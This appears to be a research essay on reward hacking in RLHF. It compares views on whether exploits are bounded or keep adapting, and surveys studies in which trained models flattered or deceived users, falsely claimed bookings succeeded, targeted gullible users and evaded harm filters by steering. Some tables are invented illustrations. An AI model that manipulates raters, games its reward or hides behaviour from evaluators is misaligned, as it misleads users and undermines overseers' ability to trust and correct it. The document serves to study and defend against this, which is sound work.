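1. Choose prompts that the policy did not see in training, and collect an answer to each from the policy before training and another after it. Write a reference answer to each prompt as well.
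2. Use the reward model to compare each policy answer with the reference.
3. Ask raters to make the same comparisons with the time and tools that raters had when they produced the training labels. Hide which version wrote each answer, and never show a rater the same prompt twice.
4. Ask experts to make the comparisons with no time limit and with access to the sources, such as the full lease.
5. Work out how often the policy's answers beat the reference according to each judge, and compare how much these percentages changed.

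The following numbers are invented. Each cell shows the percentage of the policy's answers that beat the reference, before and after training.

| What happened | Reward model | Time-limited raters | Untimed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers improved | 50%, 70% | 50%, 70% | 50%, 70% |
| The policy exploited the reward model | 50%, 70% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| The policy exploited the raters | 50%, 70% | 50%, 70% | 50%, 50% |
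| The policy exploited both | 50%, 80% | 50%, 65% | 50%, 45% |

In the last row, the reward model's figure rose by 15 points more than the raters', and the raters' figure rose by 20 points more than the experts'. Fresh ratings could remove at most the 15-point gap. To reduce the 20-point gap, the developer would have to change how people judge the answers, such as by giving them more time, a tool that checks quotations, or information about outcomes. The developer can try each of these on the same answers before paying for new training data. If raters agree with the experts when given ten minutes, the original raters had too little time.

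With 200 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small gaps mean little. The raters' approval rate can also stay the same while their judgement gets worse, for example if they accept ten more wrong answers and reject ten more right ones. The developer should therefore also check how often raters accept answers that experts reject, using only prompts that both versions of the policy answered wrongly.

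The choice of raters can also change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of ratings used for RLHF and found that inconsistent raters tended to err in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. If a developer screens raters more strictly for this check than for the original labels, the check may understate the rater error that shaped the policy.

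Experts are not always a reliable standard either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' ratings of AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well the answers handled boundaries was 0.087, which means that differences between the answers accounted for less than 9% of the variation in ratings. If the rest were random, averaging the ratings of about 42 experts would give a reliability of 0.8. But the paper attributes much of the disagreement to experts' different frameworks, so the average may not match any expert's judgement. The check works best where experts can point to a fact that settles the matter, such as clause 14.

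The bounded-defect view would gain support if most of the gap lay between the reward model and the raters and fresh ratings closed it. It would also gain support if better conditions for raters closed the gap between raters and experts, and that gap stayed closed when the developer trained a stronger policy. If the gap kept reopening, especially on new kinds of answers, the adaptive-failure view would gain support. But a policy could also learn to write answers that fool the experts, and all three percentages would then rise together, just as they would with a real improvement.

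## Decide whether the model under training acts as an adversary

A policy that learns to fool raters, and perhaps experts too, can look like an adversary, and which remedies will work depends partly on whether it is one. For example, a developer might defeat a scheming model by hiding how raters judge its answers, but this would not stop a training algorithm from producing a policy that fools them, because the algorithm needs only the scores.

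### The formal models

In Manheim and Garrabrant's models of adversarial Goodhart, a *regulator* uses a metric to choose among possible states of the world, and an *agent* with its own goal influences which states are available. When the metric is a human rating, the regulator is the developer and the states are answers.

The first model is associated with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The developer's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is true quality and X is something else that affects the rating. The agent learns this metric and then selects answers by its own metric, M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal.

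Suppose a model advises savers and has the goal of selling them an expensive fund, although a cheap one would suit them better. Raters like a confident tone. Four kinds of answer are equally common.

| Answer | True quality (G_R) | Tone (X) | Rating (M_R) | Model's goal (G_A) | Model's metric (M_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fund, confident | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Cheap fund, hesitant | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
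| Expensive fund, confident | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expensive fund, hesitant | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the model offers all four answers, the developer picks the confident recommendation of the cheap fund, which has the highest rating. If the model offers only the answers that score 1 on its own metric, the developer has to choose between a hesitant recommendation of the cheap fund and a confident recommendation of the expensive one. The second has the higher rating, so savers are told to buy the expensive fund.

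An auditor who looked only at averages would miss the model's selection. Half the answers still recommend the cheap fund, half still sound confident, and the average rating and average quality are both still 0.5. But the better answers now get the lower ratings, whereas before they got higher ratings on average. To notice this, the auditor would have to check whether the model's tone depended on which fund it recommended.

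Across all four answers, the model's metric has no correlation with its goal, but the two match perfectly for the two answers with the highest ratings. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a metric "purely parasitic", because it helps the agent only if the regulator then makes a selection. (Manheim and Garrabrant give the zero correlation for any normally distributed X, but it requires X to average zero, as it does here.)

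Manheim and Garrabrant's other models describe *cobra effects*, in which the regulator changes the agent's goal by offering an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric, G_A + M_R.

In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent changes something that affects the metric but which the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. For example, a model might start inventing customer testimonials when none of the answers people first rated contained any. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects among the available states, but does so strongly enough to cause extremal Goodhart or make regressional Goodhart worse.

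In the savings example, if the rating is added to the model's goal, the confident answer about the expensive fund has a value of 1 + 1 = 2, and the confident answer about the cheap fund has a value of −1 + 2 = 1. The model still recommends the expensive fund. If the rating counts three times as much, the values become 4 and 5, and the model recommends the cheap fund. But the extra weight also strengthens the incentive to raise the rating in other ways. If invented testimonials add one point to any answer's rating, they now add three points to its value instead of one.

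A cobra effect can occur even if the agent had no goal of its own. If its original goal, G_A, is zero, its new goal is simply the rating. However, the formula treats reward as something the agent wants, like the money for dead cobras, whereas reinforcement learning can make rewarded answers more common whether or not the policy wants anything.

### Three meanings of "adversary"

On the *intent reading*, an adversary has its own goal and misleads people because it expects them to believe it. Garrabrant's example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is an AI that does what people want during training, while it is too weak to take over, and later pursues its own plans. The Campbell's law model is similar because its agent has a separate goal and knows the metric.

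On the *manipulation reading*, a policy is an adversary if it interferes with the measurement, even if it has no aim beyond a high score. Gao and colleagues write that adversarial Goodhart occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", but they do not say whether manipulation has to be intentional.

On the *search reading*, the adversary is the training process. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if the developer changes the measure, what training reinforces changes too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the word this way. Its example of adversarial Goodhart is a model that RLHF has made agreeable, and it identifies the training signal as the adversary.

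Other sources describe the same process without mentioning an adversary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, says that optimization will "actively seek out" certain kinds of answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a proxy compresses the true goal, and that stronger optimization pushes the policy towards differences in quality that the evaluator cannot detect.

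The search reading is enough for the adaptive-failure view. Bacteria can evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another without intending anything, and a policy could likewise move from one exploit to another. Manheim describes a version of this with a single optimizer and no opponent. The optimizer stays within its constraints at first, but with more optimization power it finds a way around them, called the "nearest unblocked strategy".

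But the search reading alone does not establish the adaptive-failure view, because someone who holds the bounded-defect view can agree that training searches for exploits and still expect it to run out of them.

A policy that intended to deceive might behave well whenever it recognized a test, so clean results would be weaker evidence that the exploits were gone. That would make the adaptive-failure view more plausible, but the view does not depend on the policy intending to deceive.

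### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that adversarial Goodhart covers too many different things to be very useful and doesn't fit with the other categories. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical patterns, whereas adversarial Goodhart is defined by the presence of an agent. This difference makes it hard to show that the four categories cover every case without overlapping.

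The critic partly withdraws both objections. Goodhart's law seems hard to capture in a single formal treatment, so mixed definitions may be the best option, and "adversarial" is a good category as long as it has subcategories. One suggested subcategory is corrupted information, where an agent has so much influence over reports that deceiving the person in charge is easier than doing the job. The post compares this with executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, who inflated reported earnings because their bonuses depended on them.

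Manheim replied in a comment that he and Garrabrant had already described the category as less clear than the others. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Similarly, adversarial agents in the 2018 paper do damage by causing extremal or causal effects or by making regressional ones worse.

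We should expect some failures to be both extremal and adversarial, because the first term describes how a proxy diverges from true quality and the second describes who caused the divergence. In the savings example, the failure is extremal because confident answers have become worse than hesitant ones, and adversarial because the model withheld the answers that would have revealed this.

The best reason to keep adversarial Goodhart as a separate category is that an adversary can defeat remedies that work against other causes. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats adversarial Goodhart as just one way the world can change between when we learn about it and when we act on it. But it warns that precautions against random noise will probably fail if someone has selected the noise to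 do harm.

One such precaution is to choose at random from the top-rated answers instead of taking the best. Manheim says that this can prevent accidental overoptimization but does not protect against an agent that exploits the selection. In the savings example, once the model has withheld two kinds of answer, the top-rated half consists entirely of confident recommendations of the expensive fund, so choosing from it at random makes no difference.

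Secrecy, by contrast, is more useful against an adversary than against reinforcement learning. Garrabrant suggests that hiding a proxy may work against adversaries that are not superintelligent, as when a company does not tell employees how it measures them. A model that didn't know raters liked confidence would not know which answers to withhold. But reinforcement learning can still fit a model to the raters' tastes through the scores alone.

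This defence of the category works for the intent reading but not for the search reading. If every training process that finds an exploit counts as an adversary, almost every failure of reinforcement learning is adversarial, and the label no longer helps in choosing a remedy. It is clearer to call such a process adaptive and reserve "adversarial Goodhart" for cases involving an agent with a different goal.

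### Three cases

The readings often disagree about particular exploits. The table assumes that training made each behaviour more common because it scored well.

| Behaviour | Intent reading | Manipulation reading | Search reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong answers | Not adversarial, without further evidence | Disputed | Adversarial |
| Fabricated supporting evidence | Unknown | Adversarial | Adversarial |
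| Flattery only of users who reward it | Unknown | Probably adversarial | Adversarial |

#### Overlong answers

A policy can pad its answers without representing anything about its readers. Gao and colleagues treat length as an extremal or causal Goodhart problem. But Manheim and Garrabrant's normal cobra effect could include padding, since the policy raises the metric by changing something other than quality. Whether padding counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires affecting the rater's beliefs or only the score.

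#### Fabricated evidence

An invented quotation gives the rater a false reason to accept an answer, so it is manipulation in the ordinary sense, but it need not be a lie. A language model can produce a false quotation because it resembles quotations in the training data, and training on ratings can then reinforce the convincing ones. Wen and colleagues found that the evidence their model made up became more convincing after training, but this does not show that the model knew the evidence was false. To establish intent, a developer would need to show that the model could tell real quotations from invented ones and used the invented ones because raters would believe them.

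#### Selective flattery

Simple reinforcement can produce this behavior, although it looks the most calculated of the three because the model has to tell users apart. Suppose that users who mention their star sign reward flattery and other users penalize it. Training will reinforce flattery in conversations that mention a star sign and weaken it in the rest. The model then needs only to recognize a few words that go with reward, just as it might learn to answer French questions in French. An expert who didn't mention a star sign would see no flattery, even though the model had not planned to hide it from her.

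Gao and colleagues also mention an older case, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A person who did this would be cheating, but the system that controlled the hand was far simpler than a language model, and it is hard to see how it could have known that anyone was watching. Gao and colleagues attribute the case to labellers choosing behaviour that only appears to match their intent, and don't class it as adversarial Goodhart. So an exploit that depends entirely on what people can see is not good evidence of intent on the model's part.

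The labels for Goodhart effects are unsettled. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies the ways AI agents cheat on tasks with automatic checks. It counts an agent that reads the checker's code to find the expected output as adversarial, but it counts "output-spoofing" as extremal, even though faking an output sounds at least as much like manipulation. A developer who compares rates of adversarial behaviour across studies therefore needs to check what each study counted.

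### What has changed since 2022

Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but that later models might be capable of them. They warned that their scaling laws might then break down, perhaps through sudden departures from earlier trends. A smooth curve measured on weak models therefore gives little assurance that the trend will hold for models that can reason about raters.

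Current models are better at influencing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses for doing well.

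The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points compared with a conversation about something else, which was 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With both limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

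Accuracy seemed to matter little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a tester looking for an overconfident tone might have missed what made it effective.

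In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a short-lived effect could distort training on human ratings, because raters usually judge immediately.

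These results make it less safe to assume that models are too weak to manipulate raters, but they do not show that training on ratings produces manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade people and did not ask the participants to look for errors. Because the models depended on long, fast messages, a developer might partly remedy the problem by limiting the length of answers or giving raters more time for each claim. However, the constrained AI still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did.

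Other evidence on persuasion is mixed. *This House Debates AI* (2026) entered a language model in formal debates against human experts, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance. Training on ratings like these could raise a model's score by improving only its presentation.

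Persuasive ability also doesn't require a very large model. The University of Oxford (2025) described a study with nearly 77,000 participants in which researchers fine-tuned very small models to be as persuasive as very large proprietary ones. This study bears more directly on what training can do, but the researchers deliberately trained for persuasion.

There is also evidence that models respond to how they are scored. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents which attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Neither investigation measured how training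 on human ratings affects models. Together with the persuasion experiments, they make adversarial behaviour towards raters more plausible, but they do not show that ordinary RLHF has produced it.

### How to test for an adversary

A developer who has found an exploit can investigate what lies behind it without any further training.

1. Check whether the policy knows better. If it told the tenant that clause 14 lets her leave early, show it the clause on its own and ask whose right it describes. If it still says the tenant's, the original answer was probably a mistake.
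2. Keep the policy's weights fixed and change only what it is told about the evaluator. In one version of the prompt, a rater with four minutes will judge the answer. In another, a lawyer will check every clause.
3. Change the stated scoring rule to one that the policy did not meet in training, and see whether it finds a way to score well without giving a better answer.

If the policy can interpret clause 14 correctly but misstates it only when it expects a hurried rater, that is evidence of manipulation and possibly of intent. If it makes the same error no matter who is checking, the cause is more likely a habit that training reinforced. If it immediately exploits an unfamiliar scoring rule, it can adapt on its own, so the developer cannot assume that new exploits will appear only after more training.

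The bounded-defect view would gain some support if exploits stayed the same whatever the policy was told, because testers would be more likely to see the behaviour that users see. If the policy changed its exploits to suit each evaluator or rule, that would support the adaptive-failure view. This view could still be correct without such changes, because further training could replace one exploit with another.

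Each step can also give misleading results. Mentioning a lawyer may make the policy more careful only because it signals that the answer is important. The developer should include a version that stresses the answer's importance without saying that anyone will check it. Instructions about scoring can make a policy look adversarial when it is only following them. If the prompt says that raters prefer short answers, a short answer is not an exploit unless it leaves out something the user needed.

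A policy may also have learned different habits for different evaluators. If raters were stricter on training prompts that mentioned lawyers, the policy could become more accurate whenever it saw the word "lawyer", without any plan to deceive other raters. Evaluators that did not appear in its training make a better test. Even then, a capable policy might recognize the test and give the careful answer every time.

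## Close an exploit, retrain and see what replaces it

The bounded-defect view predicts that after a developer corrects an exploit and retrains, the exploit will stay rare and nothing will replace it. Developers can check this often because they usually train on human ratings more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as an ongoing process, with repeated updates to the preference data and reward models.

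### A round of iterated training

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models among the systems where repeated training has worked. After each round, people compare pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the developer trains the next reward model on these comparisons.

The new answers come from the latest policy, which matters because the first reward model learned from the starting policy's answers, and very few of those may have had eight clause numbers. Once training has made such answers common, raters see a lot of them. If raters mark these answers down, the next reward model will too, even if nobody at the company has noticed the exploit.

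### What the 2022 formula predicts

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies for this cycle. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The sum over k rounds is

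R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the score that a single round would reach at the same distance. The slope of the new curve is α − β − β log(d/k), which is zero at d = k × e^(α/β − 1). That is k times as far out as the peak of a single round, and the peak is also k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Rounds | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at a distance of 10.9 |
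|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Retraining moves the peak, but every round still has its own limit at a distance of 2.7, past which quality starts to fall, just as in the first round. Under the formula, each retrained reward model is therefore no harder to exploit than the one before. On the bounded-defect view, β should fall from round to round as corrections accumulate. A constant β is closer to the adaptive-failure view, but it still allows large gains if the developer stops each round in time.

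More rounds leave α unchanged, and with it the regressional part of the problem.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in separate rounds add up. It cannot hold when the number of rounds, k, is very large. With the total distance fixed at 2.7, the predicted gain rises from 1.4 with one round to 4.5 with 10 and 10.7 with 1,000. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, as in the earlier example, it gains only about 4.1 over that distance, so the predicted true gain already exceeds the proxy gain with 10 rounds.

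The problem arises because the formula starts infinitely steep. Dividing the distance into a thousand tiny rounds repeats that unrealistic start a thousand times. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but they don't know what that minimum is, and they left testing their assumptions to later work.

### Four rounds with a reliable judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran that kind of test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In place of human raters, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

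In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences however the researchers combined the data, as long as they restarted the policy each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every setup.

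One of those choices was what to do with old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried training each reward model on the latest batch alone, on a fixed-size sample from all batches, and on all batches pooled together. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Some of this advantage must come from the amount of data, since the pooled reward model had four times as much by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest batch also avoided the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Comparisons of the optimized policy's answers therefore seem to be more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting policy's answers.

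The other important choice was where to start the policy. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust option. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used the same sampling of data but restarted the policy improved every time, so the reward model probably did not cause the failure. Wolf and colleagues point to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much training, which could leave even a better reward model with no better answers to reward.

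They also tried a compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Results improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most could not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, because it discards any real progress from earlier rounds.

This complicates the comparison with the 2022 formula. Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add up, which describes a policy that continues from round to round, but that approach failed. The approach that worked restarts the policy each round and trains it with a better reward model. Its success suggests that the reward models became harder to exploit, which the bounded-defect view predicts and a constant β rules out.

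Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition from work on prediction to describe when this process would be finished. A reward model is *performatively stable* if a developer can optimize a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's answers, and get the same reward model back. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a completely different type of answer the best one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the process will settle down here, though it still could.

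### Feedback that rewards the exploit

In that experiment, the gold model's scores defined true quality, so they could not be wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines what happens when the feedback itself favours bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on feedback from simulated users, played by language models. In each round they collected conversations, had the simulated users rate the replies from 1 to 10, treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on both. They used no reward model, so every exploit had to work on the simulated users.

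| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
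| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

#### Targeting a small minority

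Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging a gambling habit, so the researchers split the simulated therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users had profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others rated the model well only for sound advice. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else sound advice.

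The model learned to target exploitable users even without text stating that they were gullible. In one variant, users were split evenly between the two groups, which differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model picked up the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It often misclassified them, and 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

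Targeting makes the exploit hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are exploitable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of their conversations. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were worse at detecting the exploit. Scores often barely changed after training, and in the 2% case they were no different from the original model's.

#### Two attempted repairs

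Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those would have concluded that the repair had worked.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

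With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. Users may find this harder to notice, because they would discover a false confirmation at the airport but may never suspect anything if they decide to stay at home.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and politics conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice conversations, many harmful replies got through because the judge did not recognize them. It missed them in the booking conversations even though the researchers had let it see the booking errors and told it that hiding such an error from the user counted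 as deception.

The booking case doesn't prove that closing one exploit creates another. In runs without a filter, the model had sometimes steered users away from booking as well as lying to them. When the filter stopped rewarding lies, the model shifted to steering, which it could already do. That could happen whether the set of exploits is fixed or gains new ones as old ones are closed. The bounded-defect view's second condition clearly failed, since a judge that had recognized the steering could have removed it too.

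The behaviour is also weak evidence about intent. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes it also included plans to manipulate them. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from this because written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer.

The experiments included no real users, and some of the settings were deliberately artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience soon afterwards. The results show what this kind of training can produce under such conditions, but not how often this happens in products.

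### Why the two experiments disagree

Each new label on an exploit counted against it in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but in Williams and colleagues' experiment each new round of feedback confirmed the exploit because users liked it. The invented scores below for the tenant's lease question show how much this difference matters.

| Answer | True quality | First reward model | After raters label all three | After a lawyer labels all three |
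|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with caveats | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong, padded with clause numbers | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong, brief and confident | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The first policy writes padded answers. Hurried raters then label a batch of them, and the reward model's score for padding falls to 6. If the batch contained no brief wrong answers, the correct answer now has the highest score, at 7, and the next policy gives it. But once that policy tries a few brief, confident wrong answers, the raters give them an 8, and after the next round the policy usually answers that way. More ratings from the same people won't change this. If a lawyer labels the answers instead, the policy reaches the correct answer and keeps giving it.

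Iterated training can therefore steer the policy towards the raters' mistakes. Paid raters are less reliable than a perfect judge but more reliable than a user who rewards a lie, so they will correct the exploits they can see but reinforce any they miss. Williams and colleagues note that using paid raters has one advantage. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

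### When correct labels are not enough

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how repeated training can fail even when every label is right. The developer retrains the reward model on the policy's answers, so the policy influences the reward model that will later score it. Standard methods don't account for this influence. The policy shifts toward answers that the current reward model overrates, the next reward model learns mainly from answers of that kind, and in some circumstances this strengthens the same errors.

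They demonstrated the effect in a simulation where true quality had a single peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the true quality of the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. This drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and enlarging the network helped a great deal. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from larger reward models, and their most successful method kept every old comparison, and so the old corrections, in the training data.

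Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty based on how an answer's score changes between two successive reward models. In its simplest form, the penalty further lowers the score of an answer whose score has just fallen, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates it. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another copy of the model supplying the preference labels. On 817 questions that test truthfulness, answers from the model trained with the penalty won 54.6% of decided comparisons against answers from standard iterated training. A version that could consult the source of the labels directly won 63.2%. These results suggest that the penalty helps, but do not show that standard training collapsed in the language model as it had in the simulation.

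### Retraining on a list of known exploits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) test the fourth condition most directly, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor. Their reward model learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements. They estimated true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model scores mental health conversations.

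Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A different judge also found a decline, from 3.85 to 3.54. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. One reply like this does no harm, but a patient who hears the same opening every time may doubt that anyone is listening. In a parallel experiment on short stories, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

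In a separate counselling run, another language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. Baldo and colleagues used the list to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts. In each pair, one reply showed a listed habit and the other showed none, and they marked the reply without one as better. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

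MindEval scores again rose and then fell, while the new reward model's scores kept rising. The new habits were mostly different from the original ones. The repair seems to have worked on much of what it targeted, and other exploits replaced the old ones, as the adaptive-failure view predicts. A routine check of the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons would have missed this, because accuracy was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after it.

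This is good evidence against expecting one thorough correction to last, but it has gaps. No psychologist rated the new pairs. The researchers picked clean replies from the old reward model's top-scoring quarter, so any bad habit missing from the list could enter the new data as an example of good counselling. They also do not say how common the "new" habits had been in the first run. If they were already present at a low rate, a longer list might have caught them.

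The researchers had more success when they kept correcting the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and could add one penalty to a list, which tended to grow. A smaller model subtracted half a point from the reward for each listed habit in a reply. The MindEval score now peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Rare habits vanished within a few steps of being penalized, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

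Continuous correction came close to keeping the defect bounded for 200 steps, if that requires only that developers close exploits faster than new ones appear. But it works only on habits that show up in several replies and that a language model recognizes as bad, and the developer has to keep checking for them until training ends.

Other recent work suggests that a repair lasts longer when it removes the means of cheating. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated 100 rounds of patching written rules and found that loopholes kept accumulating. Later answers often kept an old trick while matching the wording of the patch. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained AI agents on programming and other tasks, reports a better outcome. In one early run, agents recovered existing solutions from leftover files in 43% of their rewarded attempts at one set of programming tasks, so the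 developers deleted those files and protected the test files. On a different task, where a lenient AI grader had contributed to repeated collapses in reward, they tightened the checks and shortened the attempts. Training then stayed stable for another 100 steps, though this doesn't prove that the agents found nothing else to exploit. Deleting a file stops agents from copying it, but few faults in a counselling reply have such a definite remedy.

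### Repeating the test with human raters

In all these experiments, the labels used after a repair came from models, programs or the researchers' own rules. Commercial developers do repeatedly have people rate new answers, but a model can improve overall even as one exploit replaces another, so the success of their products doesn't show whether this happens.

To see what replaces a known exploit, a developer could retrain the reward model on fresh human ratings of answers that use it. A second reward model would get the same number of fresh ratings of ordinary answers, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of more data. The developer would then optimize one policy against each reward model, from the same starting point and to the same KL divergence. Experts with no time limit would sort the overrated answers by type, without knowing which policy wrote each answer.

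The bounded-defect view would gain support if, over several rounds, the total share of overrated answers fell and true quality peaked after more optimisation. The adaptive-failure view would gain support if the known exploit disappeared but the total share of overrated answers stayed the same. The developer should also look for each apparently new exploit in the answers of earlier policies, because one that was already present at a low rate may belong to a fixed set of exploits.

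Running only two or three rounds could easily mislead a developer. In the lease example, the policy gives the correct answer for one round before training leads it to something else the raters like. Continuing from an overoptimized policy can also distort the result. The policy may keep failing because its answers have lost their variety, which a developer could mistake for an endless supply of exploits.

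Raters who have just learned that padded answers are a problem will also watch for padding, and they may start to mark down correct answers for citing eight clauses even when all eight are relevant. Retraining on those ratings would remove the known exploit but reward the policy for leaving out things the tenant needs to know.

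## Attack the repaired evaluator again

Retraining after a repair shows which exploits one policy happens to learn. A developer can look for others by having someone attack the repaired evaluator. The evaluator may be a human rater, a reward model or a program that checks answers.

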